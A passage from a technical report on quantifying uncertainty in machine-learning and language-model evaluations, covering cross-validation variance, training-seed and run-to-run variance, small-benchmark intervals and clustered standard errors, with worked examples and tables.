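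For algorithms that researchers can afford to train only once, he recommended McNemar's test. It needs a single split and uses only the test items on which the two trained models disagree. If model A alone is wrong on a items and model B alone is wrong on b, the statistic is

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. With a = 15 and b = 5, it is 81/20, or 4.05. The test had a low false-positive rate, but it compares two models trained on one particular training set. Dietterich therefore warned against using it to compare algorithms unless the choice of training data and the algorithms' own randomness matter little.

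Dietterich recommended a new test, 5×2 cross-validation, for algorithms that researchers can run ten times. It splits the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other. The two training sets in each repetition share no items, so their results show how much the choice of training data matters, but every model learns from only half the data.

### Cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation avoids overlapping test sets. A researcher divides the data into K parts, called folds, and trains K models, each on all the folds but one. The researcher then tests each model on the fold left out of its training, so every item gets exactly one test result. The naive standard error is the standard deviation of these n results divided by √n.

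The results are still not independent. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their items, and each item is used to test one model and train the other nine. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula applied to a single cross-validation run can give an unbiased estimate of its variance for every data distribution.

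A short calculation shows the obstacle. Let μ be the expected error on an item and σ² its variance. Let ω be the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance between errors in different folds. With m items per fold, the average error has the variance

[σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n.

From one run, a researcher can average the squared errors, the products of errors within folds and the products across folds. The expected values of these averages are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ². To match the formula, the researcher must weight them by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the result is too large by μ². Subtracting the square of the average error doesn't fix this, because its expected value is μ² plus the variance the researcher is trying to estimate. The researcher therefore can't tell from one run whether the errors are high because the dataset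 raised them in every fold or because the method has a higher true error.

The previous section's unbiased estimate for repeated splits avoids this obstacle because it uses training sets that share no data. But in cross-validation with three or more folds, every pair of training sets overlaps.

### Which error cross-validation estimates

Dietterich gives two examples that call for different estimands. A company that builds one trained classifier into an instrument for identifying blood cells needs to know the accuracy of that classifier. A company whose email program learns to recognize junk mail from each user's own messages needs to know how well the learning algorithm works on average over many training sets.

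Cross-validation may suit the blood-cell company less well than it seems to, even though it uses the data that trained the classifier. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary least-squares regression it estimates the average error over training sets better than the error of the particular fitted model. Their proof assumes a linear relationship with normally distributed noise. The fitted model's true error then depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the model's fitted values and the data. Coefficients and residuals are independent once the input features are fixed, so the cross-validation estimate does not reflect whether an unlucky training set has produced an unusually poor model. The same holds for estimates from a single split or a bootstrap.

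Bates and colleagues also tested the naive interval on simulated datasets of 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression that favours using few features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate.

Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which checks cross-validation against data it hasn't used:

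1. Set aside one fold, and run ordinary cross-validation on the rest.
2. Train a model on the rest and measure its average error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results, and subtract the part due to the limited number of items in that fold.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average.

The average estimates the squared error of cross-validation itself, and a small adjustment for sample size turns it into a standard error. Bates and colleagues keep this between the naive value and √K times the naive value. (Many researchers use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, which, as *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) describes, chooses a model's settings separately within each training set.)

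Nested cross-validation needs more than 1,000 random divisions of the data, each with many model fits, to give a stable estimate, according to *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024). The same paper argues that the intervals fail for flexible models that improve slowly as data accumulate. Cross-validation trains on slightly too little data, which makes the estimated error too high, and for such models this bias shrinks more slowly than the interval does. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) obtains the nested interval from a single model fit for ridge regression and some related models.

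### A comparison of 13 methods

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, ran the largest test of such intervals so far. They compared 13 methods on 19 sources of tabular data, 18 of them simulated, with seven learning algorithms. From each source they usually drew 500 separate datasets of 100 to 10,000 observations each. They computed the intervals on every dataset and checked them against the error on another 100,000 observations. Few-shot intervals have not yet had this kind of coverage test.

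Every method did very badly on three sources with features such as extreme outliers, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues excluded these sources from their main results. On the remaining sources, they dropped any method whose 95% intervals had average coverage below 85% or were typically more than about twice the ideal width.

Two of the simpler methods have different weaknesses. Intervals from one 90/10 split had an average coverage of about 91%, but they were much wider than the best alternatives because only a tenth of the data is used for testing. Intervals from 5×2 cross-validation covered the error of random forests about 90% of the time on small datasets and far less often on large ones. Training on half the data overstates the error of a method that keeps improving with more data, and as the dataset grows, the interval narrows around that overestimate.

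The three best methods were nested cross-validation, Nadeau and Bengio's correction, and Conservative-Z, which Nadeau and Bengio also proposed. Conservative-Z repeatedly splits the dataset in half, evaluates the learning method within each half and measures how much the two results differ. Its intervals tend to be slightly too wide because each result comes from half the data.

| Size of dataset | Recommended method | Settings | Model fits |
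|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nested cross-validation | 25 repetitions, 5 folds | 625 |
| Up to 100 | Conservative-Z | 25 pairs of halves, 10 splits each | 510 |
| Larger | Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 25 random 90/10 splits | 25 |
| Larger | Conservative-Z | 10 pairs of halves, 5 splits each | 105 |

With few exceptions, these methods' average coverage stayed close to 95% for the simpler learning algorithms. Nested cross-validation did notably worse on a neural network when Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues cut it to three repetitions to save computation. The corrected interval's success is reassuring, given its rough assumption about the correlation.

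Coverage was also about the same whether they checked the intervals against the error of the particular trained model or the average error over training sets. The distinction Bates and colleagues draw between these errors may therefore matter little for many intervals, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues caution that the two errors can differ substantially for flexible methods, such as random forests with many features.

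None of the 13 methods explicitly models the randomness of the learning algorithm, and even the best ones tended to do worse when training was more random. Deep-learning researchers, by contrast, usually measure only that randomness.

### What the spread over training seeds covers

A typical deep-learning paper reports a score as "mean ± deviation over five seeds". The researchers trained the same model five times on the same data, changing only the seed, which usually sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then tested all five models on one test set.

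If S is the number of seeds, the variance of the mean score is

Var(mean) = τ_test² + σ_seed²/S,

where τ_test² is the variance from the choice of test items and σ_seed² the variance between training runs. The reported deviation estimates only σ_seed. All five models face the same test items, so no rescaling of the deviation can recover τ_test².

By contrast, an interval from resampling the test items of a single trained model includes τ_test² but treats the model as fixed. It suits the blood-cell company, which sells one model. But it can't support a claim that one training method is better than another, because another training run of either method might have scored differently.

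Researchers who store the result for every item can estimate both parts. They average each item's score over the five models and divide the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of items. They then square the result and add σ_seed²/S to estimate the total variance. This estimate is slightly too large because it counts a small amount of variation twice. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of one point between seeds, the test items contribute a standard error of up to 1.26 points and the five seeds contribute 0.45. The full 95% interval is about ± 2.6 points, although the paper would print "± 1.0".

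That "± 1.0" is not a 95% interval, even for seed variance alone. A 95% interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on each side of the mean with five seeds, and 2.5 with three. Neither part of the formula covers the variance from collecting the training data, which stays the same in every run. Repeated splits at least vary the training data.

### How much training runs differ

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters all markedly affect deep-learning results. It also noted that few researchers vary all three because doing so takes too much computing.

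Two papers from 2026 compare the variation from training with the variation from test items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and tested it on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 items. It estimates the sampling error from the items at ± 3.4 points, slightly above the simple formula's maximum of ± 3.1, and finds the variation from training roughly twice as large. The project had previously compared training recipes using a single run of each, in effect assuming that a second run would give the same score.

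*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) trained a model to find reused passages in a Latin text and measured the share of searches that ranked the right passage first. Resampling the test sentences gave a 95% interval of about ± 0.03 for this share, and its standard deviation over three training seeds was 0.029. The half-width of a 95% interval is about two standard errors, so the standard error from the test items was about 0.015. Here too, the variation from training was about twice that from the test items, although the paper calls the two comparable.

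This ratio won't hold everywhere, because larger test sets reduce τ_test² and training is much less stable on some subjects than on others. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model, reports standard deviations over three seeds that are mostly between one and three points. But for the agent Codex, the standard deviation on programming was 6.9 points around a mean of 63.9%. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that mean is ± 17 points, which is too wide to tell whether the agent had improved on the starting model's 65.0%.

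Training a model from scratch is usually too expensive to repeat many times. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of models with one to eight billion parameters that used a single run per method. Its own experiments mostly use three seeds. In one case, training broke down for one of the three, and the reported mean covers only the two runs that succeeded.

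The few measurements at this scale suggest that results from a single training run can be misleading. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) using eight seeds. Benchmark accuracies varied widely, even when the order of the training data was fixed and only the starting weights changed.

A large enough difference can still be clear despite variation between seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web pages for training, with five seeds each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run with the better data scored higher than every run with the other. Lucky seeds are therefore unlikely to have caused the difference on these benchmark questions. The evidence is weaker for larger models because the paper used multiple seeds only for its smallest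 model, which has 400 million parameters.

Pairing can help with seeds as it does with tasks. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of a short training phase on artificial data before the main training, comparing models with and without this phase separately for each of three seeds. The average score without the phase ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across seeds, and the phase raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a loss or a gain.

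Readers also have to check what a paper means by a seed. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran one trained model three times with different seeds. The resulting deviations were all below half a point, but the paper warns against using them to compare models because the test items stayed the same.

### Reinforcement learning: many runs, the same games

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, often by playing video games. Chance affects the program's starting weights, its exploratory moves and often the game itself, so results vary greatly between runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reporting one seed "an anecdote" rather than an evaluation.

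Researchers usually average the scores over a set of games and compute the interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposed using it for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies it to 56 Atari games with three runs each and repeats the resampling 50,000 times.

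Those repetitions can't make up for having only three runs. A bootstrap of n values understates the variance of their mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With three runs per game, the interval for the average over all games is therefore about 18% too narrow, and its coverage is roughly 89% instead of 95%. With ten runs, coverage is roughly 94%. The 2021 paper tested the intervals by repeatedly drawing small sets of runs from 200 runs of one algorithm, and likewise found them too narrow with three runs and good from about ten.

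The check used the same games throughout, as the bootstrap does. Every resampled dataset contains all 56 games with three runs of each, so the interval accounts for variation between training runs on those games but not for the choice of games. Suppose that the standard deviation of a program's average scores across games is five times that of its scores across repeated runs of one game. If the 56 games were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error for that population would be nearly nine times the one for the fixed set.

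## What do repeated runs of a language model on fixed questions measure?

Repeated runs of a language model on the same questions measure its run variance but not its data variance. They still make a score more precise. In comparisons between similar models, run variance can be the larger part of the uncertainty.

### Three calculations from one table

Suppose an evaluator runs a model K times on each of n items and records the scores in a table with one row per item and one column per run. Let x be the model's long-run accuracy on an item, perhaps 0.95 for an easy one and 0.1 for a hard one. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer to that item, which for right-or-wrong scoring is x(1 − x). By the law of total variance, as Miller sets out, the average of the whole table has the variance

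Var(average) = Var(x)/n + E[σ²]/(nK).

The first term is the data variance, and the second is the run variance. Adding items reduces both, but adding runs reduces only the run variance.

The evaluator can calculate three different standard errors from this table:

- Average each column, and divide the standard deviation of the K run averages by √K. Every column contains the same items, so the result reflects only the run variance and gives a closed interval.
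- Average each row, and divide the standard deviation of the n item averages by √n. Item averages differ because some items are harder and because K runs leave some luck in each average. The result therefore reflects both terms and gives an open interval.
- Pool all nK answers as if each belonged to a separate item, which gives √(p(1 − p)/(nK)) for an overall accuracy of p. This is wrong, because it divides the data variance by K although rerunning the model adds no items.

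In one of Miller's examples, the items' accuracies x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and E[σ²], the average of x(1 − x), is 1/6. The table gives the standard errors for 198 such items.

| Runs per item | Run variance only (points) | Run and data variance (points) | All answers pooled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
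| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

An evaluator can calculate the standard error of 3.6 for new items from one run per item, because the spread of scores across items includes both the variance between items and the variance between runs. Calculating the 2.9 for the fixed items requires at least two runs per item. At ten runs per item, the pooled standard error is half as large as it should be for new items and about a fifth too large for the fixed items. An interval based on the fixed-item standard error of 0.9 would contain the model's accuracy over the superpopulation only about 58% of the time.

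The LeetCode intervals from Zhou and colleagues, described at the start, show the same pattern. In their simulations, pooled 95% intervals almost always contained the accuracy on the fixed problems, but contained the accuracy over the superpopulation only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals built by resampling whole problems, keeping each problem's runs together, contained the superpopulation accuracy about 95% of the time.

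### How far repetition can narrow an interval

Even unlimited runs leave the data variance in place. Compared with a single run, they can reduce the total variance by a factor of at most

1 + E[σ²]/Var(x).

In the example this factor is 3, so repetition can narrow the open interval by up to 42%. Zhou and colleagues measured a median factor of 1.34 on the LeetCode problems, which allows a reduction of up to 14%. For the model whose answers varied most, the limit was 23%. Repetition helped so little because, on about 80% of the problems, the models either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. Zhou and colleagues used a low setting for randomness in the models' answers and caution that the factor could be larger at higher settings.

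Coding agents, which work through a problem in many steps, can be less consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. This experiment produced the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned at the start. One agent, based on a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so its result changed between attempts on 37% of the problems.

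Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate that if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs nine runs of each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between them. This calculation includes only run variance, so it applies only to these 500 problems. A claim about other problems must also account for the data variance of the difference.

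The best division of a budget between items and runs depends on their costs. If a new item costs c_item and one run on it costs c_run, the most precise design uses

K* = √(E[σ²] × c_item / (Var(x) × c_run))

runs per item, as Zhou and colleagues derive. If new items cost nothing, the evaluator should run each item once and spend the whole budget on more items. If an item costs as much as 100 runs, the optimum is about five runs on the LeetCode problems and 14 in the example with evenly spread difficulty. Two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate of the two variances, which an evaluator needs before deciding whether further runs are worthwhile.

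### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against using this setting to remove run variance, for two reasons.

First, setting the temperature to zero can turn run variance into data variance. Suppose the items are true-or-false questions with the same evenly spread accuracies as before. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it previously gave more often, so it always gets an item right if x was above 0.5 and wrong if x was below. The run variance disappears, but Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error for 198 items is still 3.6 points. Ten runs at the original temperature would have reduced it to 2.2 points, but further runs at temperature zero reproduce the same answers.

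The second reason is that lowering the temperature to zero can change the score. If the per-question accuracies are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model averages 67% at the original temperature and 75% at zero. The 75% describes the model under a different setting, so it isn't a more precise estimate of the 67%.

On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang split the variance of the differences between models into run variance and data variance at two temperatures. Run variance was larger at 0.8 and data variance was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the average score of their Qwen-based coding agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they set the temperature to zero.

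Even at temperature zero, the agents' scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding errors and to the way servers process requests in parallel, both of which can change which token is most likely. In one case, two runs produced the same text for 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

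### When two similar models answer the same items

Run variance matters more in a paired comparison than in a single model's score. Pairing removes the effect of shared item difficulty but not the randomness in the models' answers, which is independent between models. Suppose both models have the same run variance and data variance, and their accuracies on the items have correlation ρ. The difference then has twice the run variance of one model but only 2(1 − ρ) times its data variance. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, run variance is twice the data variance for a single model, four times for a pair with ρ = 0.5, and 20 times for a pair with ρ = 0.9.

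Averaging over runs therefore helps more in a comparison than for a single score. Miller calculates the smallest difference that a test on 198 items would detect 80% of the time, for two models with a correlation of 0.5. Increasing the runs from one to ten reduces this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation uses a data variance of 1/9, but Miller's formula gives 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points.

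Wang measured these variances on many real benchmarks using what the paper calls an all-pairs comparison. For each benchmark, this method calculates the variance of the score differences across items for every pair of models with reasonably close scores. Where there are several answers per item, it splits this variance into its two parts. The comparison covers more than 100,000 pairs of models and millions of answers. The split needs a correction when there are few runs, because the uncorrected calculation counts random variation left in the item averages as data variance. In a test with five runs on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the uncorrected data variance was typically off by about 70%.

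With one run per item, the total standard error of the difference between two language models is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. On 500 items with accuracy near 50%, this is 2.2 points, so a difference has to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant. Wang explains this with a simple statistical model in which the same items are hard for both language models and most items are either very easy or very hard. Data variance and run variance then each make up half of p(1 − p) for one language model. In the difference, the data variances cancel and the two run variances add up to p(1 − p).

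Wang also found that run variance usually exceeds data variance in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from the runs was typically more than twice that from the questions. It was about six times as large in a comparison on SWE-bench Verified of two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per question, the scores of the two trained models differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. The difference rose to 3.5 standard errors after Wang averaged the answers of five successive versions of the model from each training run.

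These results weaken a general criticism of intervals that reflect only run-to-run variation. If two models are similar enough, nearly all the uncertainty about their difference comes from the runs, so such an interval is almost wide enough for new items too. How close it comes to the full width also depends on the number of runs. The table gives the interval's width as a share of the full width, with the ratio of run variance to data variance measured at one run per item.

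| What the interval describes | Run variance ÷ data variance | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two training runs from the same model (SWE-bench Verified) | 36 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| Difference between two finished models (MATH500) | 4 | 82% | 67% | 53% |
| Score of one model (evenly spread difficulty) | 2 | 71% | 53% | 41% |
| Score of one model (LeetCode, median) | 0.34 | 38% | 25% | 18% |

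With five runs, a nominal 95% interval would have about 93% coverage in the first row but only 38% in the last. Adding runs makes the estimate more precise, but the interval then captures a smaller share of the total variance, because more runs shrink only the run variance and not the data variance, which the interval omits. The MATH500 row assumes a ratio of exactly four, so its percentages are slightly low for a typical pair.

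Wang reports some exceptions. Run variance is smaller at low temperatures and for agents that use a fixed rule to choose their final answer. Near chance level on multiple-choice tests, the total variance is larger than the simple model predicts. All the benchmarks score correctness, and the analysis treats their items as independent, though they often aren't.

### Both intervals on one benchmark

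*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, by Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), reports both kinds of interval. The benchmark has 100 programming tasks written by professional engineers and gives partial credit for incomplete solutions. Seven models attempted each task five times, though Gemini 3.8 Flash has results for only 99 tasks. The main interval is based on how much a model's average score varies from task to task. Vrdoljak and colleagues say they also give the run-to-run interval so that results can be compared with those from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, two other benchmarks for AI agents.

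| Model | Score | 95% interval over tasks | 95% run-to-run interval | Average standard deviation between runs of a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ± 4.7 | ± 1.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ± 5.5 | ± 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ± 3.7 | ± 0.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ± 4.3 | ± 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ± 3.3 | ± 1.4 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ± 3.7 | ± 1.4 | 13.0 |
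| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ± 3.5 | ± 1.2 | 10.1 |

The intervals over tasks are about two to nine times as wide as the run-to-run intervals. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and that leaderboards with only run-to-run intervals understate that uncertainty.

The conclusion about the top two models depends on which interval is used. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points. Combining their run-to-run intervals, with a multiplier suited to five runs, gives about ± 2.9 points for the difference, so Opus is clearly better on these 100 tasks. The paired interval over tasks runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points, which includes zero, so it is unclear which model would be better on other tasks of this kind.

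These figures are compatible with Wang's findings, although the two papers' results seem to conflict on which variance is larger. Subtracting the run variance from the variance implied by the paired intervals gives a rough estimate of the data variance. With one run per task, run variance would be about equal to data variance for Opus and Astra, nearly twice as large for DeepSeek and Grok, and almost five times as large for Qwen and DeepSeek. Averaging five runs divides the run variance by five, which leaves it at about a fifth, a quarter and a half of the total for these three pairs. An interval for the difference based only on run-to-run variation would therefore be too narrow.

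The run-to-run intervals are also imprecise. Each is based on the standard deviation of only five run averages, but uses the multiplier 1.96 instead of 2.78, the Student's t value for five runs. The interval for Claude Fable 5.1 looks particularly unreliable, because it is by far the narrowest even though that model's scores on the same task varied the most. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that the variation averages out across tasks, but that is true of every model, and an average standard deviation of 16.9 points over 500 runs still implies an interval of at least about ±1.5 points. The five averages were probably unusually close together by chance.

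An evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating the variance between runs for each item, averaging it over the items and dividing by nK. Wang compares the two methods on simulated data, with five runs on 100 items that a model gets right half the time. The estimate from run averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from single items. The estimate from run averages is typically off by about 70%, and the estimate from single items by about 3%. The single-item method requires the random variation in scores to be independent between items. That holds when a model generates its answers separately, but not when the runs come from different training seeds, because a poorly trained model may do worse on many items at once.

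### Run-to-run intervals in other papers

Some researchers treat run-to-run intervals as a remedy for having few items. In *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models on 145 tasks that involve looking up public data. Because the benchmark is small, they ran every model eight times and calculated 95% intervals from the eight scores. They cited Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE as precedents, but used the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution because eight runs are few. Their training method raised the score of a nine-billion-parameter model from 35.3% ± 2.5 to 41.4% ± 1.0, and that of a four-billion-parameter model from 16.0% ± 2.0 to 29.3% ± 1.7.

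Kim and colleagues conclude that these gains are not an artifact of the small benchmark. Eight runs on the same 145 tasks can't establish that, because any luck in the choice of tasks affects all eight. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two models run once each on 145 tasks has a standard error of about four points. The smaller model's gain of 13.3 points is well beyond what chance would explain, even allowing for the choice of tasks. The larger model's gain of 6.1 points is below the threshold of two standard errors, or about eight points. Averaging eight runs lowers this threshold, and much the same tasks are probably hard for a model before and after training, which would lower it further, so the gain may also hold for new tasks. Confirming this would require the score differences on each task.

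Wang considers Terminal-Bench's use of run-to-run intervals incorrect. These intervals suit an evaluation only if its particular items matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important unsolved problems. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability.

Other papers report run variance without presenting it as the whole uncertainty. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic models, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the standard deviations are below one point. The largest, averaging 3.1 points, is on a benchmark with 100 questions. Scores on small benchmarks tend to vary most between runs because the run variance of a score is inversely proportional to the number of questions. These scores also have the largest data variance, which the three runs don't measure.

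*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, states which source of variation each of its statistics reflects. It computes confidence intervals by resampling the test's short scenarios, and separately reports how often a model gives the same answer when asked again. It notes that neither statistic covers changes in the wording of the prompt.

### Small benchmarks

Even an interval that includes the data variance can be too narrow on a small benchmark. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several interval formulas on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 items. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets of each size for every accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer items.

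The formula fails most visibly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers 20 of 20 questions correctly gets an interval of 100% ± 0, even though it might get another question wrong. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers. Its coverage in the simulations was also too low.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for independent right-or-wrong items. One is the Wilson interval, which for k correct answers out of n is

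[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p = k/n and z = 1.96. It pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, most strongly when n is small, and never extends below 0% or above 100%. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates it with the results. The updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

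| Correct answers out of 20 | Usual formula | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Paired comparisons have the same weakness, as the interval of ± 0.000 for the bird photographs showed. In the simulations, only the Bayesian methods stayed close to the intended coverage for paired differences on small benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates the correlation between the two models along with their accuracies. They accept that the usual formula works well with thousands of items, but argue that evaluators can't easily tell how many are enough and that the alternatives take little extra effort.

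The Wilson interval assumes one answer per item, so it doesn't work for repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues tested Wilson intervals on pooled runs, and the intervals' coverage was far too low for new problems. With several runs per item, the evaluator has to start from the item averages. In their simulations, a bootstrap that resampled the 99 item averages had coverage of 93.5% to 94.8%.

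## What counts as one independent observation?

Five answers to one question are weaker evidence of how a model will perform on new questions than one answer to each of five questions, because the five answers all depend on the difficulty of the same question. Different questions can also share features, such as a reading passage, an author or a class of images. These questions form a cluster, and treating them as independent usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

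### Clustered standard errors

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. For benchmarks like this, Miller recommends the clustered standard error,

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ).

SE is the usual standard error for n independent questions, s_{i,c} is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score over all questions. The sums cover every pair of different questions within each cluster. A pair increases the variance if the model scored above average on both questions or below average on both, and reduces it if one score was above average and the other below. The formula leaves out pairs from different clusters because it treats clusters as independent. The factor is 1/n² because each score has a weight of 1/n in the average.

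There is a quicker way to get nearly the same number. For each cluster, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average. Square these totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. The table at the start of the report included 500 questions on 100 passages, where the model gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong. With an accuracy of 80%, each of the 80 good passages has a total of 5 × 0.2 = 1, and each of the 20 bad ones has 5 × (−0.8) = −4. The clustered standard error is

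√(80 × 1² + 20 × 4²) / 500 = 0.04,

or 4.0 points, compared with 1.8 points for independent questions.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would have given the same precision. This is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Equivalent independent questions |
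|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

The size of the correction depends on the number of questions in a cluster and the correlation between their scores. If every cluster has m questions whose scores have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same formula as for few-shot tasks from one dataset. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and the ratio implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage and a correlation of about 0.1, so ignoring its clusters makes the intervals only slightly too narrow. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading benchmarks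 are probably too narrow.

To compare two models, an evaluator applies the same formula to the differences between their scores. If a passage is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels. The remaining clustering comes from passages that suit one model better than the other.

### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap can handle clusters if it resamples them whole. For DROP, this means drawing 588 passages with replacement and keeping all the questions on each, so a passage drawn twice contributes its questions twice.

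*Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) derives the variance that six such schemes produce when all clusters are the same size. Redrawing whole clusters gives (b − 1)/b times the correct variance for b clusters, the same shortfall as in a bootstrap of training runs. Redrawing single questions without regard to clusters gives a variance that is much too small, as does keeping every cluster and redrawing only the questions within it. Redrawing clusters and then questions within them gives a variance that is somewhat too large, because the cluster averages already include the random variation from individual questions.

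The factor (b − 1)/b hardly matters with 588 clusters, but with only a handful it makes the interval too narrow. The standard error is also a rough estimate in that case, because it is computed from so few cluster averages. The table shows both effects for clusters of equal size with normally distributed averages. The last column is the coverage of an interval that extends 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on each side of the estimate.

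| Clusters | Bootstrap standard error too small by | Typical random error of the standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 29% | 88% |
| 17 | 3% | 18% | 92% |
| 588 | 0.1% | 3% | 95% |

The middle row would apply to ExpertCrowd-SWE, whose 100 tasks come from 17 authors, if an evaluator clustered the tasks by author. Very unequal cluster sizes make the problem worse because one large cluster can dominate the result.

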